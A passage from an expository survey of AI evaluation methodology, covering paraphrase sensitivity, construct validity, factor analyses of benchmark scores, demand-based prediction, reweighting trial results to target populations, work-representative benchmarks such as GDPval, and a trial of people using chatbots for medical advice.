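Accuracy on the original wording differed from average accuracy across the paraphrases by up to 15 percentage points. The direction varied with the model and the task. On a rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than on the paraphrases, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model scored higher. Some rankings also changed. On the task about causes, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one on the original wording but lower on the paraphrases.

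Jo and Wilson also measured how far a model's answers to a single question varied across paraphrases, and report typical deviations of 10 to 50 points. This probably overstates the effect of wording, because they appear to have asked each paraphrase only once, with a setting that makes the model's answers quite random. A model that chose between two options at random would show a deviation of 50 points even if wording had no effect on it. The 15-point differences are better evidence because they compare averages over many questions.

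The same data also show how much the conclusions depend on the theory. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, so the choice between them mattered little for deciding which model was best. Item response theory separated some models that had similar averages, and it needed fewer questions to do so. One Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at sorting words into categories, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

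The theory mattered much more for deciding which skills a model lacked. In one analysis, Jo and Wilson matched skills to tasks in a way that left weak social reasoning as the only possible explanation for a model's poor film recommendations. In another, they also allowed for a lack of knowledge about the world. This markedly raised the estimates of social reasoning, although the models' answers hadn't changed.

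These were weak models even by the standards of 2025. A smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two OpenAI models from that year, found differences of up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger ones on graduate-level science questions. The results count against any theory on which these models respond only to the underlying problem. They don't show what else the models respond to, because the paraphrases changed vocabulary, sentence structure and layout at once. To test whether one of these matters, an experimenter would have to vary it alone.

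### Defining a capability by its relations

A paraphrase test assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as reasoning. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that researchers should settle this before they write any questions. It takes its approach from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who proposed in 1955 that a psychological property gets its meaning from its relations to other properties and to things people can observe. They called this web of relations a nomological network.

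For reasoning, he starts with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities. It treats reasoning as a broad capability made up of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, judging a syllogism or planning several moves ahead. According to the theory, people who reason well also tend to have good working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Other research suggests that reasoning is largely unrelated to emotional intelligence.

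A researcher following Freiesleben would write a benchmark for each narrow task and check that two independently written benchmarks of the same task agree. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the task scores. The researcher would then test many models and correlate their scores. Reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores, which psychologists call convergent evidence. Reasoning scores should also be unrelated to emotional-intelligence scores, which is discriminant evidence. If those two did correlate, the reasoning benchmark might be measuring something else, such as skill at following instructions.

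This means that claims about "reasoning" have consequences that can turn out to be false. Some studies suggest that language models reason very well but have poor working memory, a combination that doesn't fit the network. Freiesleben admits that no simple rule settles whether the benchmarks are bad in such a case or the human theory doesn't apply to language models. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers have only recently begun to check them carefully. A review of 445 benchmarks found that only about half came with any evidence that they measured what their designers claimed.

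Freiesleben's main opponent is the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test measures a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding at present. Researchers who study the internal workings of language models have found parts that help with narrow tasks, such as adding numbers, but nothing that corresponds reliably to reasoning as a whole. He accepts Borsboom's point that correlations don't establish a cause, but thinks they can still justify using the word "reasoning" to describe and predict what a model does.

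Starting from a theory of human abilities poses a practical problem, because language models can memorise test questions from their training data and improve when developers make them larger, and neither has a counterpart in human testing. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that applying the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to language models distorts it, and prefers to start from the models' scores. Freiesleben argues in effect that people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend, so the human theory is the right place to begin, though he expects it to need revision.

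### Is there one general capability?

Researchers who start from scores usually use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities (factors) that could explain the correlations among many test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found a general factor in such scores for over a century. Language models show the same pattern, often more strongly.

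Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.64. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Model size, measured by number of parameters, accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor. When he removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

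Kearns concluded that the general ability reported in earlier research is mostly a proxy for the size of the AI model. He built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor then split into factors that accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He interpreted the largest as covering simple tasks such as counting objects, the next as covering tasks that need some grasp of meaning, such as spotting sarcasm, and the smallest as covering problems with many steps.

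His own results cast some doubt on this account. When he kept the curve but left size out, the factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve apparently broke up the dominant factor. Size was also a poor predictor. Kearns held back one task at a time, fitted each method to the models with the lowest 80% of scores on it, and predicted the scores of the rest. Size alone gave an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 for his model and 1.47 for a rival method that also used scores on the other tasks. The other scores evidently contain a lot of information that size does not. The difference between his model and the rival was not statistically significant.

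Leading developers no longer publish the size of most of their models, so it's hard to repeat this analysis on the strongest systems. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. Zhu took scores from the 6 July 2026 version of a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests all models with the same harness. After dropping models with too few scores, Zhu had 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as low or high reasoning effort, so the same model can appear several times.

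Zhu asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything distinctive. Companies use rankings on them to decide what to buy, but that makes little sense if an overall score would give them the same information. Four of the study's twelve benchmarks are economic. GDPval consists of professional tasks, Terminal-Bench of jobs done through a computer's command line, and the other two of conversations in which the model must also use tools. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long documents and following instructions.

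Only 96 configurations, from 89 distinct models, had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The main tests therefore describe those 96, not all 421. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data:

| Prediction | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The leading factor carries more than 50% of shared variation | 74.5% | Yes |
| Release date accounts for at least 30% of the differences in that factor | 50.5% | Yes |
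| Adjusting for release date cuts the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| After that adjustment, the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Only one factor passes the test | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one overall average does | Smaller error overall, and clearly so on three of four benchmarks | Yes |

The near miss on the 15-point threshold isn't very informative, because the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points. The data are compatible with both no drop and a very large one. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

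The last two rows disagree about whether the economic benchmarks form their own factor. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more than a factor found in random data would, and only one passed. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, the economic benchmarks did group together, but the factors were strongly correlated and the estimates were imprecise.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in economic scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81% and reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark's variance is about 1. So the benchmarks contain a little information that a single average misses.

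The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, and by slightly more on average, so the result doesn't make the economic benchmarks special. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three could still help predict it, and Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four together would have been a stricter test. The result held for methods that add up weighted scores, but methods that use decision trees predicted better from the single average. The tree methods made larger errors overall, which is a reason to trust them less, but the plan hadn't specified which method would decide the matter.

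The two tests can disagree because they have different standards. A factor has to explain a good deal of variation to stand out from random data, especially with only 96 cases, whereas patterns too weak to count as a factor can still improve a prediction a little. Zhu recommends running both tests and reporting which one a benchmark passed. Buyers are better off comparing models released at about the same time, since much of the difference between older and newer models is associated with their release dates.

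The number of capabilities found also depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60, using different rules for when to stop adding factors. Allowing for a curved relationship split the dominant factor in the BIG-Bench Hard data. A similar adjustment to the leaderboard scores instead raised the leading factor's share to about 92%. It is too early to say that language models have one capability, or any other particular number.

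### What a common factor can't identify

A common factor shows that scores on different tests rise and fall together across a particular group of models. A model's results on some tests therefore help to predict its results on others, and a long list of benchmarks may contain less information than its length suggests. But very different causes can produce the same factor.

To see why, imagine twelve benchmarks that draw on twelve unrelated skills. Developers improve every skill a little each year, so the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is

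$$y_{ij} = t_i + u_{ij},$$

where $t_i$ depends only on the model's release date and $u_{ij}$ is the model's strength in that one skill, unrelated to all the others. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}.$$

If the variance of $t$ is 4 and that of $u$ is 1, every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8, close to the average of 0.79 in Zhu's data. Factor analysis would find one dominant factor, even though no model in this example has a general capability. Among models released on the same day, the correlations would be zero.

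Neither date nor size fully explains why real models' scores are correlated. In Zhu's main analysis, the leading factor still accounted for about 60% of the shared variation after the adjustment for date, and the BIG-Bench Hard tasks remained correlated after the adjustment for size. The remaining correlation could come from a general reasoning process inside the models, or from some companies spending more on training, collecting better data or using more practice questions like those in the benchmarks. Adjusting for date doesn't settle the question, since newer models often score higher because they are more capable.

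This is a difficulty for Freiesleben's approach too. Every pair of benchmarks on the leaderboard was positively correlated, and the economic ones correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. A new reasoning benchmark would therefore very probably correlate with a working-memory benchmark even if it measured reasoning badly, which makes the convergent check easy to pass. The discriminant check is much harder, and even a good benchmark may fail it because stronger models do better at everything.

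Identifying a mechanism requires an intervention. A developer could train two versions of a model that differ only in size, or only in whether their training included multi-step problems, and see which scores differ. Researchers could also disable the part of a network that supposedly does the reasoning. If the theory is right, scores should fall only on tasks that need reasoning. Kearns says that his data can't support causal claims and proposes experiments on a model's internal parts as a next step.

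### Predicting results on new questions

The most successful predictions so far come from a different approach, which describes what each question demands instead of looking for correlations between benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for rating these demands. Eleven concern mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five concern areas of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more.

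A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As must be Es, given that all As are Bs and no Cs are Ds, might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds. Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and checked that people broadly agreed with its ratings.

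The remaining two scales cover explanations for a model's results other than ability. One rates how unusual a question is, since a model is more likely to have memorised a familiar one. The other rates how much work a question involves, because ten easy sums are harder to get all right than one but need no more mathematical ability. A separate measure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

The team then ran 15 language models on the questions and defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. This ability shouldn't change much with the test's mix of difficulty, as Burden requires of a capability. It also doesn't depend on which other models were tested. Such dependence is a weakness of factor analysis, and of item response theory when evaluators estimate difficulty from a group of models.

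The ratings also showed that a set of Chinese civil service questions designed to test logical reasoning made considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

To test the scales, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether a given model would answer a given question correctly, using only the ratings. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.50. The program scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks excluded from its training, and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were excluded. These figures are averages that give more weight to the stronger models.

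A language model that the team trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text did equally well on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. This suggests that the ratings capture something general about the questions, whereas the language model partly learned the peculiarities of particular benchmarks. The simpler program's predicted chances of success were also close to the actual success rates, differing on average by about 1 percentage point for familiar tasks and 4 for new benchmarks.

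GPT-4o produced the ratings and was also one of the 15 models tested. The program predicted its results better than those of any other model, which could be because the ratings reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular. But the methods that didn't use the ratings also did best or nearly best on GPT-4o, so it may just be a predictable model.

Zhou and colleagues describe their method as giving causal explanations. If a question requires level 4 of some ability and the model has only level 2, they would say the model fails because it lacks enough of that ability. The method's predictions don't establish this cause, because the program learned from each model's past results which ratings tend to go with failure, and it would predict just as well if those ratings were only correlated with the real cause.

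The same caution applies to their comparison of different kinds of model. Knowledge scores depended mostly on size. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. But these models differed from the others in other ways too, and only about 300 questions tested their understanding of other minds.

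*Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small sets of benchmark questions, so that evaluators can test a model with less computing. It doesn't independently test whether the abilities are real.

All 15 models are now old, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, dates from 2024. On new benchmarks, the predictions lost the most accuracy for models like o1 that are trained to reason at length. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happened because their 20 benchmarks covered only some combinations of demands and included very few questions hard enough for the best models to fail. They expect that wider coverage would make predictions for new benchmarks as accurate as those for familiar ones, which could be tested with harder questions and newer models.

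## How is a result turned into an estimate for a defined population?

A theory of what a model can do may predict its answers to new questions, but a firm deciding whether to buy the model needs an estimate for its own staff and work. To produce one, an evaluator has to specify the quantity to estimate, define the population and find a list of its members. The evaluator can then sample from the list or adjust a result from elsewhere.

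### Naming the quantity

The same test can produce very different figures, depending on which quantity people want. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, gave AI models tasks from professional jobs and estimated how much time the models could save. By the experts' own account, the tasks took them 404 minutes on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was 90 times as fast. But a professional would have to check GPT-5's work, which took 109 minutes on average, and graders preferred that work to a human expert's only 39% of the time. If the professional tries GPT-5 once and does the task unaided whenever the result falls short, the expected time in minutes is

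$$4.5 + 109 + (1 - 0.39) \times 404 \approx 360.$$

That makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast as before. For the older GPT-4o, the two figures are 327 and 0.87, so trying it first would have slowed the professional down.

The first figure compares a model with a person. The second, which is usually the one a firm wants, compares a person who has the model with a person who doesn't. That figure may be too pessimistic here because it assumes that the professional redoes every task on which GPT-5 lost. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing entries most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human's work.

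A firm running its own trial might choose as its estimand the average percentage-point change in its current employees' scores on a set of work tasks when it gives them the model in addition to their usual tools.

### Why "users of the model" is too vague

Many claims about AI concern "users", which could mean everyone with an account or only people who opened the product this month. The word could also include people whose employer pays for the model and people who reach it through another company's app. These groups probably differ in skill and in what they ask for.

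The estimate also depends on whether it averages over conversations or over people. Suppose a model has 100 users. Ten of them hold 50 conversations a week each, and 90% of those conversations succeed. The other ninety hold one conversation a week each, and half of those succeed. The success rate is 84% across all 590 conversations, but 54% when averaged across the 100 people. A provider planning its computing capacity might want the first figure, while a charity that wants to know whether the model helps ordinary people needs the second.

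Once researchers have defined the population, they need a sampling frame, a list from which they can draw its members. For a firm's employees, the staff directory is a good one. If researchers draw 400 employees from it at random and give half of them the model, the average effect in the trial estimates the average effect in the firm without any adjustment.

In practice, the directory may omit contractors, and employees who like AI may accept the invitation more often than other employees. Most published trials have no such list, because researchers recruit through advertisements or online panels. Some populations have no list at all, such as people who will start using AI next year. When researchers can't sample the target population, they can sometimes reweight results from a different population.

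### Reweighting a trial

Suppose a trial measures how much access to a model improves people's scores. Of the participants, 80% are skilled AI users, who gain 20 points, and 20% are unskilled, who gain 2. The average gain is

$$0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 2 = 16.4.$$

A firm is thinking of giving the model to its staff, of whom only 30% are skilled. If skilled and unskilled employees would gain as much as their counterparts in the trial, the firm should multiply each group's effect by that group's share of its own staff and add up the results:

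$$\hat{\tau}^* = \sum_g p^*_g\,\hat{\tau}_g = 0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 2 = 7.4.$$

Here $p^*_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the target population and $\hat{\tau}_g$ is the trial's estimated effect in that group. The firm would gain less than half of the trial's average effect, even though the trial was sound and the model is the same.

For this calculation, the trial must report effects separately by skill, which many trials are too small to do well, and the firm must measure skill in the same way as the trial did. If the trial used a practical test and the firm asks its employees to rate themselves, the 30% may describe a different group.

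The new estimate is also less certain. Suppose the trial had 400 participants, half of them with the model, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 25 points. At 95% confidence, the trial's average would be 16.4 plus or minus about 4.9 points, and the estimate for the firm would be 7.4 plus or minus about 7.8, a range that includes zero. The firm's margin is wider because 70% of its estimate depends on the 80 unskilled participants.

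### When reweighting goes wrong

If nobody measured skill, the firm can't do this calculation. It might instead use something the trial did record, such as whether people had paid for a chatbot subscription. Suppose 80% of participants had one, and 90% of subscribers were skilled, compared with 40% of the others. Subscribers would then gain 18.2 points on average and the others 9.2, so the average across all participants would again be 16.4.

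If the firm has already bought everyone a subscription, reweighting by subscription gives an estimate of 18.2, which is further from the true 7.4 than the unadjusted 16.4. This is because a subscription was a sign of skill among people who chose to pay for one, but everyone in the firm has one regardless of skill.

*External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives an example with the same structure. Researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect depends on age but is the same in both cities for people of the same age, they can reweight the Los Angeles results to match New York's ages. But suppose they recorded only language proficiency, which is associated with age but doesn't influence the effect. If proficiency differs only because New Yorkers learn languages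 earlier, and ages are the same in both cities, the researchers should use the Los Angeles result unchanged. If it differs because New Yorkers are older, they may need to reweight. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why proficiency differs.

A group may also be missing from the trial. If every participant was skilled, the firm knows only that its average gain is $0.3 \times 20 + 0.7x$, where $x$ is the unknown effect on unskilled staff. If $x$ could be anywhere from −5 to 20, the average gain lies between 2.5 and 20. Statistical software will often still produce a single number by extending a trend from the participants to people unlike any of them, but that number depends entirely on the assumption that the trend continues.

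### The assumptions, stated formally

Let $Y(1)$ be the score a person would get with the model and $Y(0)$ the score without it. Let $S = 1$ if the person is in the trial, and let $X$ stand for the characteristics that researchers measured. Reweighting by $X$ requires that

$$Y(1) - Y(0) \;\perp\; S \mid X,$$

which means that among people with the same $X$, those in the trial would gain neither more nor less than those outside it. The measured characteristics therefore have to account for whatever influences both who takes part and how much they gain. A trait that influences only one of these does no harm. Random sampling makes the condition true, and so does an effect that is the same for everyone.

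Reweighting also requires overlap, so that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the trial:

$$P(S = 1 \mid X = x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the target population.}$$

Both conditions concern people, but the treatment and the outcome also have to match, or at least produce the same average effect. If participants had a model with a case-law database and the firm's version has none, no weights can correct for that. Nor can weights correct for circumstances that never varied within the trial. Suppose the firm forbids staff to upload clients' documents, but every participant was free to upload anything. Researchers could apply the result to the firm only by assuming that the ban makes no difference, or by using other evidence of how much it matters. Weaker assumptions are enough if the only question is whether the effect is positive or negative.

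If the assumptions hold, there are three common ways to calculate the estimate. One is a weighting estimator, which weights participants so that the trial sample resembles the target population. In the example, each skilled participant gets a weight of $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ and each unskilled one a weight of $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$. Another is an outcome-based estimator, which uses the trial to predict each employee's score with and without the model, then averages the differences across the firm.

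With two groups these methods give the same answer. They can differ when researchers adjust for many characteristics at once, because they then need a statistical model of who joins trials or of how scores depend on those characteristics, and either model may be wrong. A doubly robust estimator uses both. It starts from the predicted gains and corrects them by the weighted errors that the predictions make in the trial. Suppose the outcome model wrongly ignores skill and predicts a gain of 16.4 for everyone. It is then 3.6 too low for skilled participants and 14.4 too high for unskilled ones, and the correct weights repair the mistake:

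$$16.4 + 0.3 \times 3.6 - 0.7 \times 14.4 = 7.4.$$

If the weights are wrong but the outcome model is right, the model's errors average out to about zero and the estimate is still 7.4. The method therefore works if either the weights or the outcome model is right. It can't correct for differences in skill if skill is unmeasured, because neither the weights nor the outcome model can then include it.

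Pearl and Bareinboim show how to check whether any such calculation is possible. Researchers draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect and add a marker pointing to each variable that might work differently in the two populations. In the age example, a marker points to age but not to the outcome, because the researchers assume that people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

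The effect is transportable if researchers can rewrite it so that every term comes from either the experiment or observational data on the target population. Pearl and Bareinboim give rules for doing this, called the do-calculus. If a marker points directly at the outcome, researchers generally can't estimate the effect in the target population from the experiment, though they sometimes can from observational data on that population.

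The diagram also helps when the treatment changes the variable in question. Suppose the gain from a model depends on how often people consult it. How often they consult it is a result of having access, so the firm can't look this up for each employee beforehand and treat it as a fixed trait like age. It needs to know how often its staff would consult the model once they had access.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers readily list threats to external validity but rarely state the assumptions under which a result would carry over. They suggest that listing threats makes an author look prudent, while stating an assumption clearly invites criticism. Buyers have good reason to ask for these assumptions, because they can check them. For example, a manager can find out whether the firm's staff are about as skilled as the participants, but can do little with a warning that results may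 not generalise.

### Tasks are a population too

Tasks can be reweighted in the same way. In the earlier legal example, changing the mix of routine and hard questions lowered one model's score from 80% to 50%. When a trial involves both people and tasks, researchers may need to know the share of each combination of type of person and type of task. If skilled employees bring the model harder problems, those shares can't be calculated from knowing only that 30% of staff are skilled and 40% of problems are hard.

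*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), separates benchmark accuracy, on the exact questions asked, from generalised accuracy, on the wider set of similar questions. Inconsistency between attempts at the same question adds uncertainty to both estimates, while differences in difficulty between questions add uncertainty only to generalised accuracy.

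With $n$ questions and $k$ attempts at each, let $w$ be the average variance between attempts at the same question and $b$ the variance between questions. The standard errors are

$$\text{benchmark: } \sqrt{\frac{w}{nk}} \qquad\qquad \text{generalised: } \sqrt{\frac{b}{n} + \frac{w}{nk}}.$$

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model always gets half of them right and gets each of the others right 60% of the time. It averages 80%, with $w = 0.12$ and $b = 0.04$. The 95% margins, in percentage points, are then:

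| Attempts at each question | These 200 questions | The wider set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.8 | ±5.5 |
| 10 | ±1.5 | ±3.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.8 |

Repeating the test can remove all the uncertainty about these questions, but the margin for the wider set stays at or above 2.8 points unless the evaluators write more questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without enough evidence to tell which would do better on similar questions. NIST illustrates this with results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions and one of its three benchmarks. It also warns that the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by $\sqrt{n}$, gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

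Keller and her co-authors also tried generalised linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. These gave similar accuracy figures with narrower intervals for the wider set. The added precision depends on extra assumptions about how abilities and difficulties combine, which evaluators can partly check. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of the report, lists small benchmarks and comparisons of many models among the cases that suit the method. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a related approach for tests whose tasks fall into groups within groups.

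None of these methods identifies the wider set of questions, and nobody has a list of what is in it. The interval is correct for whatever population the benchmark would be a random sample of, which may not be one anyone cares about. A law firm would still have to compare the benchmark's questions with its own work.

### Benchmarks that try to represent real work

GDPval is a serious attempt to start from the population. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within these, they chose the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance and frequency. The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and an AI model classified each one as digital or not.

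This gave 44 occupations with combined earnings of about $3 trillion a year. Experienced professionals then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, for a total of 1,320. Expert graders compared the models' work with humans' work on a smaller public set of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work 47.6% of the time.

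The choice of occupations follows a clear rule. The choice of tasks within them is much looser, because professionals wrote up work they considered typical and nobody drew tasks at random from a record of what people did that week. Reviewers rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but that rating applies to each task separately. A set could consist entirely of typical tasks and still omit most of the job. The public set covers 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, or 14%. (The 1,470 are presumably the tasks of the chosen occupations, since the whole database has more than 18,000.)

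The 47.6% also gives every occupation equal weight, however many people work in it. An estimate of how a model would do across the workforce of these occupations would have to weight each occupation's result by employment or hours worked. The models also did best on tasks that take a person under two hours and worse as the tasks got longer, so a firm that mostly does short tasks should expect a different figure from one that runs month-long projects.

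GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that need confidential personal data, specialised company software, conversation with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. It also gives the model nearly all the background it needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to infer the missing context. Employees often have to work out what a task involves before starting it, so GDPval covers only the office work that remains once someone has written a good brief.

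*JobBench* (2026) instead defines its population as the tasks that experts most want to hand over to an AI system, and includes 130 of them from 35 occupations. This suits a company designing a product for those experts. The results would be a poor estimate of how much of their whole job a system could do, because people may prefer to delegate tedious work and keep the parts that need judgement.

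Other benchmarks represent the workforce less well. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Most of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers favour work that is easy to specify and check. With this mix of tasks, an average across the benchmarks mostly measures programming, and reweighting can do little for legal work because there are so few legal tasks.

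Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to cover all US occupations. They searched about 4.5 million real conversations from public collections for ones that matched the 2,087 work activities in O\*NET. They found at least 50 usable requests for only 143 activities, or 6.9%. They estimate that a much broader and more expensive search would have reached at most 38.6%. For the remaining activities, they had one AI model play a worker and describe what that worker might ask, and another model check the result.

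For 20 activities that had both real and invented requests, the two sets ranked the ten AI models in similar but not identical orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. This check is impossible for the activities that had no real requests, which the invented ones were meant to cover. Wan and colleagues found that models ranked similarly there too (0.86), but they compared invented requests with other invented requests, so a shared artificial style could have produced the agreement.

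The scores are also relative, because an AI judge decided whether each answer was better or worse than one from OpenAI's o3-mini. This can help a buyer choose between models, but a model that beats o3-mini on 70% of accountants' requests may still give many accountants wrong answers. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better and closer to finished work. Their own requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with their estimate of more than $500,000 for GDPval's, so they could cover a wider range of work, though less realistically.

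A claim about a narrower population is easier to support. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with workers who rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The final test used tasks and workers that were not in the data used to tune the judges, but the occupations were the same. The results therefore apply to new tasks and raters within those occupations, as the paper states. The workers came from an online panel and their experience was self-reported, so they may not be representative of their occupations as a whole.

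### Usage records as a sampling frame

AI companies, unlike academic researchers, have records of what people ask their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes summaries that sort conversations by O\*NET task. The underlying records are an excellent sampling frame for claims about current conversations with Claude. Anthropic could draw conversations at random and estimate what share involve programming, or how often the model makes a mistake.

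Anthropic's usage records are a much worse sampling frame for work in general. According to Wan and colleagues, the January 2026 edition covers 17.2% of O\*NET tasks, because it reports only those that appear in enough conversations or accounts. The missing tasks include physical work, work that people haven't thought of giving to a model, and work that their employers don't allow them to give to one. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot and predicted substantial time savings on many tasks, 79% of which had low usage in Anthropic's records. The exact share is doubtful because the savings are simulated.

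*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compared the same kind of usage data with an estimate of how much of each occupation's work AI can do. The correlation was 0.60 across all occupations and 0.48 among those that mainly involve thinking. Usage is therefore only a rough guide to where AI could be useful.

Public collections of conversations have different gaps. Many of the collections Wan and colleagues used come from free chat services and a website where visitors compare models, so they overrepresent people who like trying out chatbots. The activities found in them account for only 31% of the Claude usage that could be matched to O\*NET. Improving existing software and tutoring students, the two most common activities in Anthropic's data, were missing. Some of this gap is due to the limited search, since similar activities, such as writing code and preparing teaching materials, did turn up.

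Success rates from usage records also tend to overestimate how well a model would do across all work, because people stop giving it tasks on which it fails. Suppose an accountant has ten equally common kinds of task and the model can do four. After a month of trial and error, the accountant uses it only for those four. The records would then show a success rate near 100%, although the model can do only 40% of the job. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) warns that a task's presence in usage data doesn't show that AI can do it reliably, and proposes testing AI agents on such tasks separately.

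The reweighting formula can then combine each task's share of use, from usage records, with the model's success rate on that task, from the tests. The result estimates how well the model handles the tasks people bring to it now. The estimate needs new shares whenever a better model leads people to bring different tasks.

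## Do results for a model alone carry over to the people who use it?

Combining usage records with test scores shows how well a model would do if people set out their tasks as clearly as the testers did. Real users often leave out information, and they have to decide what to do with the reply. In trials in medicine, biology and software, people usually benefited less from using models than the models' own scores would suggest.

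### Medical advice

The widest gap appeared in a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford. Bean, Rocher and colleagues recruited 1,298 people online, selected to match the demographics of UK adults (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). Participants read about a person with symptoms, then had to name the likely condition and choose the next step, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain (The Express Tribune, *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*).

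Some participants consulted a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used their usual resources, which Gulf Today (2026) lists as internet searches, their own experience and the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Models alone | People with a model | People without one |
|---|---|---|---|
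| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | at most 34.5% | 47.0% |
| Chose the right next step | 56.3% | at most 44.2% | about the same |

In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, senior author Adam Mahdi says the difference in diagnosis between chatbot users and Google users was statistically meaningful. The models alone were nearly perfect at naming conditions, but people who used them did worse than people who didn't. The models were much less reliable about what to do next, so even users who followed their advice exactly would often have chosen wrongly.

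In the transcripts, users often left out facts that the model needed. About half of the mistakes appeared to be the users' own, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but with those details it would probably have suggested gallstones. VentureBeat reports that models also misinterpreted what users told them. Small changes in wording could produce very different advice.

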